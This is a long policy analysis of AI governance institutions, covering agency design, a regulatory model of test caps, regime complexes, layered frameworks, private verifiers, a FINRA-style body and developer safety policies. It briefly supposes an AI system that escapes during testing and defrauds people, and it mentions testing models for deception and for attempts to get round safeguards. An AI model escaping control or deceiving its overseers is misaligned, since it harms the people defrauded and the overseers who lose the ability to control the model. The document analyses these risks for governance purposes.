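| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −5 | 9 | 3.25 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 19 | −15 | 2.875 | 0.9375 |

The distance between x₂ and its correct value doubles in every round under the obvious pairing but halves under the swapped pairing. The two agencies in the swapped pairing therefore soon come close to the solution without talking to each other.

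The swapped pairing works because outside testing has twice as much effect on misuse as access restriction does, while the two have equal effects on accidents. Testing therefore has the stronger relative effect on misuse, even though the misuse agency would mostly want to limit it. A legislature that matched instruments to agencies by name would probably get the pairing wrong.

Negative amounts of testing or restriction mean little in practice. If neither can fall below zero, the obvious pairing instead cycles endlessly, with x₁ alternating between 1 and 7 and x₂ between 3 and 0. Companies would face strict access rules one year and almost none the next.

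The result also depends on how the agencies behave. If both instruments start at zero and each agency moves only halfway towards its preferred setting at every turn, even the obvious pairing converges, and after three rounds x₁ is 3.375 and x₂ is 1.125. Agencies that consulted each other could do even better. Nobody knows the real coefficients for AI, or whether they stay the same from one generation of models to the next, so the example shows only that separate agencies can make things worse while each does its own job competently. The danger comes from instruments that affect each other's targets. If wage insurance had no effect on misuse or accidents, a labour ministry could run it alone without causing this problem.

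### A model with uncertainty and disagreement

The worked example assumes that both agencies know what their instruments do. With AI, the size of the harm is uncertain, and developers and regulators often disagree about it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model that includes this uncertainty and disagreement.

The model has two periods, one developer with a finished AI product, and N identical households. The product benefits each user but may also harm them, for instance through manipulation. It can also harm other people, by helping fraudsters or spreading false information, and this external harm grows with the number of users. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test, releasing the product to a limited group to learn about its effects. In the second period, it can sell to everyone or withdraw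 the product. The developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the rest of society, and argument alone does not change its mind.

Without regulation, the developer sells too readily. Suppose a product is worth $20 to each user, and each extra user costs each of a million households 0.003 cents. The external harm is then $30 per user, more than the product is worth. But the developer bears at most one household's share of that harm, so it sells anyway.

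The textbook remedy is a corrective (Pigouvian) tax, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. Guerreiro and colleagues consider two versions.

**A charge for actual harm** works like liability. It would fully align the developer's interests with society's if everyone held the same beliefs. But if the developer in the illustration expects external harm of only $10 per user, it expects to keep about $10 of the $20 after paying the charge, so it goes ahead even though the regulator expects a loss of $10 per user.

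**A charge for expected harm**, which the regulator sets in advance using its own estimate, does better. In the second period, the regulator can get the release decision right by taxing away all the revenue from a harmful product. The size of the test is harder to get right. An optimistic developer thinks the test will probably clear its product, so it overrates the value of testing and wants to expose too many people. The tax would have to correct for exactly how optimistic the developer is, but the regulator cannot see this, and the developer would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. One tax rate for all developers would be right only on average.

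The policy that reaches the social optimum in the model has two stages. If the expected external harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows only a test with a capped number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

The size of the cap depends on how quickly a test produces information. In the model, a test on μ users has a probability of (μ/κ)^α of revealing something useful. Here κ is the number of users at which the test is certain to do so, and α is a number below 1. If α is one half, a test on a hundredth of κ has a one-in-ten chance of success. The best cap is

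μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), or κ if that is smaller.

Λ is the expected benefit of the information relative to the expected harm of exposing one more person. When α is one half, doubling Λ quadruples the permitted test size, up to κ.

With a cap, the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants a test at least as large as the cap allows and will sell exactly up to the cap. A tax could have the same effect by confiscating the revenue of anyone who exceeded the limit, but it would then function as a cap. The cap also works when a developer cannot pay for all the damage it causes, a problem that weakens a charge for actual harm even if everyone agrees about the risks.

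There are precedents for limiting a product's release at first. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing of April 2026, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks first. They say that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a firm would do this voluntarily.

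### Why the 2023 and 2026 versions disagree

The first version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that regulatory approval was not enough and that governance should rely heavily on liability.

In that version, everyone agreed about the risks, but the developer also chose how novel to make its product, and more novel products had more uncertain effects. Approval could keep a harmful product off the market but could not stop developers from aiming for too much novelty, because they cared less about the external harm than the regulator did. Unlimited liability solved the whole problem. When liability could not exceed a developer's revenue, the best practical policy was to combine it with mandatory testing. This policy did not require developers to get permission before release, and it came close to the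 optimum as long as testing was cheap. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, a summary for general readers, concluded that frameworks built on a single solution were unlikely to work.

A January 2024 revision kept this result, but by March 2025 the two-stage policy had replaced it. The three economists had added disagreement about the risks, which undermines liability because optimists underestimate what they will have to pay. They had also removed the choice of novelty from their main model, and with it the reason approval had fallen short.

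The conclusion changed because the assumptions did, and in reality both problems probably exist. Developers decide how risky a model to train, and they tend to be more optimistic than the public about the result. A government facing both problems would probably need to require approval for releases and use a second instrument, perhaps liability, to influence the earlier decision about training. This would follow Tinbergen's rule, and one agency could still apply both instruments. According to the 2026 paper, the best policy depends on which problem is larger. Liability works well if developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risks, while testing and approval work better if they disagree sharply or if developers cannot pay for the damage.

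The later model also exposes a weakness in management-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum would let companies take the lead in judging their own risks because companies know their products best. But a developer that sincerely underestimates the harm will build that error into its plan, and an auditor who checks only whether the company follows its plan would find nothing wrong.

The two-stage policy has its own weak point, the regulator. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who is too pessimistic would keep useful products off the market and count this as a success. The policy also needs a test that reveals the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow some uncertainty to remain after the test, and treat misalignment and misuse together as sources of external harm, so one test has to detect both. A test on a few thousand willing customers might reveal ordinary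 errors fairly quickly. It would be less likely to attract fraudsters who wait for the full release, and would reveal little about jobs that employers cut only after the product had proved reliable.

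## The case for overlapping institutions

A national legislature can decide which agency holds which policy instrument, but no authority can do that for states. Governments therefore deal with AI through many international bodies, most of which predate the problem. The International Labour Organization covers work, separate UN agencies cover aviation and shipping, and diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. Calls for one international agency are partly a reaction to this fragmentation. Other writers think the fragmentation is unavoidable, and some of them think it is useful.

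In international relations, a regime is a set of rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow on some subject. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define a regime complex as a network of three or more regimes on the same issue, whose memberships overlap and whose rules may interfere with one another. Klein and Patrick (2024) write in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that no institution in such a network has authority over the others. The regime complex for climate change includes a UN convention, a scientific panel, development banks, a network of cities and a coalition of financial firms.

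Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade governance near the centralised end and environmental governance towards the fragmented end. They use the history of these and other regimes to weigh six considerations about whether to centralise AI governance.

### Power and cost

One advantage of a central body is political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of world trade, and its members have to treat one another equally. Its rules are influential enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that restrict trade, for fear of breaking them. By contrast, states do not have to defer to the UN Environment Programme when environmental treaties overlap, and this has led to turf wars and contradictory policies.

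One contradiction concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments encouraged industry to switch to HFCs because they do not deplete the ozone layer. But HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so this policy worked against efforts to limit climate change. The misuse and accident agencies in the worked example had the same problem. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction for HFCs, the Kigali Amendment, and are still phasing it in. They managed this without a central environmental authority, but three decades may be too long to wait for a correction in AI policy.

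Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. Many of the hundreds of environmental agreements have their own secretariats, meetings and reporting duties. Governments have to pay for all this, and the poorest find it hardest to take part. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI by 2020. Civil society groups could not afford to attend meetings all over the world, and each organisation had to hire its own machine-learning experts, who were in short supply.

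### Speed, brittleness and membership

Slowness is an argument against a central body. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks have become much longer. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties.

The trade figures are weaker evidence against centralisation than they look. Both negotiations took place under the same agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so the delay probably had more to do with the number of countries and the range of subjects. An AI body with universal membership would have the same difficulty, but a small central body might not. Cihon and colleagues also expect talks on AI to be slow because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know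 far more about it than most governments do.

A central body can also be brittle once it exists. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The body may also fail to adapt. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. Even the WTO proved vulnerable when its appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. If a flagship AI institution failed in public, governments might lose interest in better proposals. A regime complex would fail that badly only if all its parts failed together. Still, brittleness depends a good deal on design, and founders can reduce it with expiry dates or scheduled renegotiation.

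Another argument for decentralisation is that a treaty can rarely have both many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement wanted the United States to join but expected the Senate to reject firm obligations, so they settled for national pledges and periodic reviews, which the president could accept without the Senate. This weakened the agreement for everyone, and American membership still turned out to be temporary.

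Smaller arrangements can sometimes avoid this problem. A US-led partnership of Asia-Pacific countries obtained non-binding climate commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, and some scholars think this helped. For military AI, Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to negotiate separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use. A powerful state that would reject a single treaty covering all three might still ratify one of them.

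### Forum shopping and coordination

Forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to give the result one wants, can help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines gave up on slow UN talks and took the issue to a new forum, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. By 2020, campaigners against autonomous weapons were threatening to do the same. But states can move an issue to a forum with no power so that they appear to be acting on it.

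Policy coordination can also favour either a central body or separate institutions. A central body avoids conflicting mandates and gives states one obvious place to negotiate, but separate institutions can organise themselves. Several international organisations have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate conference. The best example is trade, where the GATT and many regional, bilateral and sectoral agreements gradually came together to form the WTO.

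Both sides can use the trade example. A central institution did grow out of scattered agreements, but the process took from 1947 to 1995, and Cihon and colleagues note that forum shopping and inaction prevailed for many of those years.

They did not settle whether AI governance should be centralized. They thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of AI issues could be beneficial, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and wanted someone to monitor it.

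### Is fragmentation good or just the best available?

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, provided much of the theory for a more positive view of overlapping institutions. In a polycentric system, many bodies of different sizes make their own decisions about a shared problem. Ostrom argued in a 2010 article on climate change that such systems let some places act before the whole world agrees. Different bodies can try different policies, and others can copy what works.

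Cihon and colleagues doubt that AI institutions will divide tasks sensibly on their own. Supporters of polycentric governance tend to assume they will, as if institutions were firms in a market. But a few countries and companies control most of the computing power and expertise, so they would dominate this market as its customers.

The theory also suits some of the four risks better than others. A country that introduces wage insurance helps its own displaced workers whatever its neighbours do, and a hospital regulator can prevent accidents in its own hospitals. But one country's carelessness with a misaligned frontier model may harm careful countries too. Local experiments are therefore a weaker substitute for agreement between states on misalignment and cross-border abuse.

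Kerry and colleagues are the most enthusiastic about decentralised efforts, which they call "the best fit" for AI and compare to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but see the duplicates as natural experiments, some of which will fail.

Their best evidence is a series of handovers between institutions. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7 group of wealthy democracies in 2016. The G7 passed the work to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then drew on those. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD then developed a system for companies to report how they apply it. This is quick compared with treaties. But the principles and the code are voluntary, so the series is better evidence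 that institutions can pass on ideas than that they can restrain anyone.

Klein and Patrick also think a regime complex suits AI, because different institutions can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Each can choose the members it needs, so one body may include technology companies while another admits only governments. Progress can begin with non-binding declarations while treaties remain out of reach. However, Klein and Patrick worry more than Kerry and colleagues about the drawbacks. They expect gaps and redundancy if no one directs the whole, and rivals such as the United States and China may set up competing bodies. They cite cyberspace governance as a warning.

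*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes the present arrangement as a "weak" regime complex that has left serious gaps. For example, all 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed tools into practice. Roberts and colleagues would still rather strengthen existing institutions than create a central agency, mostly because they think an agency is unrealistic. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspires many proposals, began in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and benefited from a consensus about nuclear danger that AI lacks.

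Their strong regime complex would have shared goals, agreed divisions of work, and ways to settle disputes. A trusted expert body would supply the common evidence. They would have liked the UN to provide one but doubted that it could, so they suggested the OECD as a stopgap. They call their plan "no panacea".

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further in accepting differences between national rules. It describes 2025 as the year when the hope of global coherence gave way to incompatible regulations, and predicts that the important decisions will be made where organisations use AI, such as in lending, drug research and hospitals. This is plausible for accidents and bias, which depend heavily on the setting. But the advice that companies should learn to navigate the rules is mainly about coping with fragmentation, and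 gives little reason to think that fragmentation makes anyone safer.

Kerry and colleagues would therefore want many institutions even if states could agree on a central one. Roberts and colleagues rely far more on the fact that states cannot agree on one, and Cihon and colleagues leave the question open. If fragmentation is good in itself, governments should add forums, whereas Roberts and colleagues would usually improve existing ones first.

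### Three tests for a regime complex

Cihon and colleagues proposed three tests to find out whether a regime complex is working:

- **Conflict:** how far do the principles and rules of different bodies contradict one another?
- **Coordination:** do the bodies take steps to complement one another, for example through joint projects?
- **Catalyst:** does the complex organise itself to fill gaps in governance?

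They suggested surveys of experts, maps of the links between institutions, and software that searches official documents for contradictions. They wanted the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board to review the results regularly, so that governments could decide whether to centralise.

The table lists the main bodies and talks to be tested. The entries for the OECD and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, cover steps up to early 2025.

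| Body or talks | Who takes part | Main function | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviews evidence | Preliminary report in July 2026, then short briefs on single themes |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states, with companies and civil society | Annual discussion | Geneva in July 2026, New York in May 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Binding rules on AI and human rights | Adopted in May 2024 |
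| OECD | 44 governments in its AI partnership | Principles, company reports, incident data | Merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI in 2024 |
| US–China talks | Two governments | AI incidents and military risks | Summits in September and November 2026 |

Kerry and colleagues think no broader consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree, so talks between the two countries matter a great deal. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The CBS News report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working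 groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go well beyond the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two countries still disagreed over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

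### How the institutions do on the tests

There is little open conflict between rules, mainly because few of the bodies can make binding ones. Vague wording also hides disagreement. All the G20 governments support fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues observe that the EU applied this principle by moving to ban facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity.

The split over human rights was more visible at the first UN dialogue. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, but the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. If these governments tried to turn their principles into binding rules, the contradictions would probably become more obvious.

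UN agencies also compete with one another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, describes agencies fighting over mandates as donations shrink and lobbying governments to take their side. Governments therefore limited the UN's role in the scientific panel to administrative support and had several agencies provide it.

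Coordination has improved. The G7 and the OECD share work, and the UN panel has to present its findings at every dialogue. The panel has a better chance of keeping up with the technology because it publishes annually, whereas the climate panel's assessments take six or seven years. The faster schedule leaves less time for review. Governments also do not formally approve the findings, which protects the panel's independence but may make its reports easier for them to ignore.

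The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives members of the G7, the OECD and other forums a place to compare approaches with everyone else, without replacing those forums. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Participants agreed most easily on access to AI and the skills to use it. The co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

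The **catalyst** test gives the worst result. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare or machines that outperform people at every task. The new institutions have filled some other gaps. Governments now have a common scientific assessment, and the Council of Europe convention gives people in countries that ratify it binding protection for their human rights. But the convention leaves out national defence, and countries have historically been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's treaties. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the statements at Geneva about a forum to stop AI development from threatening peace or security.

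The panel's own assessment makes that gap hard to dismiss. Bengio, its co-chair, said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The US–China channel addresses part of the danger, but only between two governments. If the attacker in the hospital case were abroad, the hospital's government could order tighter permissions for the agent but would need foreign police to make an arrest. The channel might help only if the attack came from one of the two countries and targeted the other.

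The situation could improve in 2027. The new co-chairs of the dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold intergovernmental talks on priority areas for international AI governance. The results will feed into a UN review in September. On the evidence so far, the complex is good at sharing information but much worse at producing commitments on the most dangerous uses of AI. This weakness is a reason to strengthen the complex, but it does not show that a central agency would have obtained those commitments from the same governments.

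### The advantage of powerful states

Critics of regime complexes object that powerful states gain most from a choice of forums. The history that Cihon and colleagues review largely supports this. The United States led most of the successful attempts to move an issue from one forum to another. Developing countries wanted a UN trade and development body to deal with intellectual property, and they protested when richer countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Unlike a small country or charity, a rich government or company can also send representatives to every meeting.

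China may be creating another choice. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for AI governance. A smaller country could gain some bargaining power if two sides compete for its support, but it might also come under pressure to pick one.

The objection is weaker as an argument for a central agency, because powerful states would shape that too. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had American support, and Cihon and colleagues suggest that they may only have given state power an institutional form. Powerful states can also refuse to join. Those with the most advanced military technology have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, and the United States has rejected a new global structure for AI. A single forum would remove one of their advantages but not the larger one,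 which is that an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without them.

Weaker states do better when at least one forum includes everybody. The UN dialogue gives them a place to speak, and the panel gives them evidence they could not afford to produce themselves. Kerry and colleagues accept that agreements that begin in the G7 need support from many more governments. Help with the cost of attending would remove one obstacle, but it probably would not be enough in the bodies that write technical standards. Roberts and colleagues cite research on financial regulation which found that civil society groups objected less often as proposals became more technical. They conclude that such groups lack the expertise as well as the money to contribute much, and would rather ask whether standards bodies should make decisions about values at all.

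## The case for layered and modular frameworks

Layered frameworks stack different kinds of rule, such as laws, standards, tests and certificates, and assign each kind to a different institution. They try to settle in advance how much power a standards body has over values, which depends on what the law above it has already decided. Modular frameworks divide the work by risk, with separate rules for misuse, accidents, misalignment and labour effects that all draw on a common core.

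A government could combine the two designs, but they address different problems. Layers connect a general law to a specific test. Modules let legislators change the rules for one risk without reopening the rules for the others.

### From principles to certificates

*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), by the legal scholar Urs Gasser and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida, describes an early layered design, with three layers between AI applications and society. The technical layer, at the bottom, covers algorithms and data and provides the means of checking what a system does. The ethical layer applies principles, such as human rights, to what those checks reveal. The social and legal layer turns principles that enough people accept into laws and institutions. Gasser and Almeida expected technical standards and principles to come first and legislation to follow once AI applications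 had matured.

In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) start from the law and work down. They think earlier layered models organised the subject well but often left it unclear how to test compliance. The table shows what each layer provides to the next, with fairness as the example.

| Layer | Main owner | What it passes on | Example for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
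| 1. Laws and policies | Governments, multilateral organisations | A general requirement | High-risk systems must undergo checks for bias |
| 2. Standards | Standards organisations | Detailed requirements | Ways to assess bias at each stage of a system's life |
| 3. Assessment procedures | Standards organisations | A test method for each requirement | Step-by-step checks of the data and the model |
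| 4. Tools and metrics | Academics, researchers, industry | Software and scores | Free toolkits from IBM, Microsoft and Google |
| 5. Certification | Developers, auditors | A verdict for buyers and users | Independent certificates, which are still rare |

The model is useful for finding where a policy breaks down. Agarwal and Nene apply it to incident reporting and find gaps in every layer. Few laws require reports, and no global standard defines an AI incident. The two main voluntary databases use different definitions, so their figures are hard to compare or combine. They have no common method for judging how serious an incident was, volunteers and staff enter the data by hand, and nobody certifies that a company reports properly. If a legislature required reports but left the other gaps open, it could not add up the reports it received.

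A lower layer can also cover less than the layer above it. India's fairness standard, for instance, so far covers only data in tables and models that learn from labelled examples, so a buyer could not use it to judge whether a chatbot is fair.

The choice of metric matters even more. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job, and 30 of the 100 in another. A system that picks exactly the qualified applicants satisfies "equal opportunity", which compares how qualified people fare in each group. But it fails "demographic parity", which compares the groups' overall success rates, here 60% and 30%. Both metrics are common. Choosing between them is a decision about values, and in the five-layer model, whoever writes the software in layer 4 could easily end up making it. A law that named the metric would prevent this, but it would be harder to update.

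Agarwal and Nene do not want one regulator in charge of all five layers. They point out that a fairness test for a hospital would differ from one for a telephone company, and that each industry already has its own regulator. They also warn that small firms may not be able to afford the standards, tests and certificates. They call for coordination between the layers but do not say who should settle disagreements.

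### Private regulators with a public licence

In the five-layer model, auditors check developers, but it is less clear who checks the auditors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving that job to a government commission, which would license private regulators that had technical and legal credibility and were independent of the industry. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards. A frontier developer could choose a regulator, submit to annual audits and receive a certificate.

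In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover the developer's own use of a model, so a company could still be sued if its system escaped during testing and defrauded people.

Ball defends this protection by comparing AI with other technologies that much of the economy relies on. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the telephone company. Lawsuits are also expensive, and by most estimates only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. Without some protection, Ball argues, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first serious safety standards by deciding unusual cases one at a time.

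Competition between private regulators might keep costs down and let them try different methods, but it might also lead developers to pick the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer under that regulator would then lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But the commission might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty. If three of the biggest developers shared a regulator, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

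Joining is also voluntary. The optimistic developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model most need outside checks, but they would expect few lawsuits and so have little reason to accept audits in exchange for protection.

Ball allows for weaker versions of the protection. It could apply only up to a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a claimant could try to disprove. The scheme deals mainly with physical harm and loss of property. It has no rules on jobs, although Ball's list of tasks for frontier developers includes sharing data on how people use their models, so that economists can study the labour market.

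### California's voluntary verifiers

California has enacted a much reduced version of this idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the state's bill on independent verification organisations. The bill lost several parts in the legislature. An early draft might have protected certified developers in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A later draft would have created a state commission with two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

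The governor signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. Its text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the commission nor the legal shield. An existing department, the Government Operations Agency, has until January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify as verifiers and when they lose that status. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. A company may pay the verifier that assesses it, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

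The law does not require developers to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit could therefore help a developer in court, but a bad one could presumably hurt it, so a developer with doubts about its product has a reason not to request one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first of its kind in the country. The law's main effect may be to create a supply of credible auditors for later laws to use. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

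### A FINRA for frontier AI

In a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single national body instead of competing ones. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. FINRA is a non-profit company, but it reports to a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can approve, edit or veto its rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

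Hassabis's body would get most of its money from the industry, so that it could pay for computing power and expert staff. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from.
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release.
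3. The body and government laboratories test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.
4. The developer works with the body to fix serious weaknesses that appear after release.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Models below the benchmarks would be exempt.

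Sam Altman and Elon Musk both praised the proposal, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation (Fortune, 2026). The Trump administration was considering a similar body that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body he proposed to be running by the end of the year.

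One objection is that FINRA depends on the law and the public agency above it. A Cato Institute commentary traces the system to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let stock exchanges largely govern themselves but gave the SEC reserve powers. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, compared those powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door. A 1938 law extended the arrangement to associations of brokers, and Congress later made membership compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public. Expulsion from FINRA can therefore put a broker out of business, whereas a developer that declined to share a model during the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would lose only some prestige.

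The courts have also insisted on a real role for the public agency. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the idea, says a federal appeals court objected in 2024 because FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge. The piece recommends a five-year limit on any compulsory AI body, so that it has to prove its worth.

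Many supporters accept the objection. Lawfare has argued for self-regulation with binding rules that the government can approve or change, which is close to what brokers have now. But the agency overseeing the self-regulator needs to understand what it is approving. Lawfare reports that under the plan the White House is reviewing, the new body would report to the SEC. The SEC knows how brokers work, but it would have to hire people who could judge a test of an AI model for biological weapons risk, and such people are scarce.

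Industry money is another concern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the credit ratings that issuers of securities paid for before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this concern by having more public than industry members on its board. The Council's article proposes going further by keeping industry money away from whoever defines "safe", while letting developers pay for shared testing equipment. In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a supporter replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make this influence public. That is a fair point about lobbying, but it does not show that the body's tests would be honest.

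Hassabis's plan covers misuse and some misalignment, but it would do less about models that cause harm before anyone plans to release them, as in the cyberattacks MacCarthy and Beier describe. The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that the public would trust a body that examined what companies and security agencies fear but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

### A common core

Modular designs try to address that last problem. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, sets out five principles, including that governance should be targeted and modular. They want policymakers to keep an up-to-date list of the ways AI could affect the world and use it to decide which tools suit which risks.

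Some work would be wasteful to repeat for every risk, and this belongs in the core. A modular framework might share three things:

- **Incident reports.** A hospital or bank files one report, in one format, and the core passes it to everyone who needs it.
- **Testing capacity.** The same experts and computers can test a model for cyberattack skills one week and for deception the next.
- **A register of models.** It records which products run on which model, so that a fault in one product leads investigators to the others.

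The modules contain the rules. An abuse module might require checks on customers, an accident module might limit what agents can delete, a misalignment module might require developers to monitor their own systems, and a labour module might provide wage insurance. Each could have its own legal basis and experts.

Modularity is in tension with another of Bremmer and Suleyman's principles. They want the regime to be watertight, because a single country or company outside it could release a dangerous model. Modules make it easier for states to join mainly by letting them leave out the parts they dislike. A sensible compromise would be to let states choose among most modules but require every state to accept the core and the rules on the most dangerous models.

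### Developers' safety policies

The leading AI companies already use something like this internally. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separately tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "high" and a "critical" threshold, defined by what a model can do. A model that reaches "high" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development as well. A single internal group reviews the evidence for all three and advises the company's leadership.

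The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has tracks for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment.

These policies show how easily a company can change one module. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks in April 2025 and left it to its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a closely related risk. Neither company had to rewrite its rules on biological weapons. Modules make it easier to update a policy when the evidence changes, but they also let a company remove one that has become expensive, and outsiders cannot appeal.

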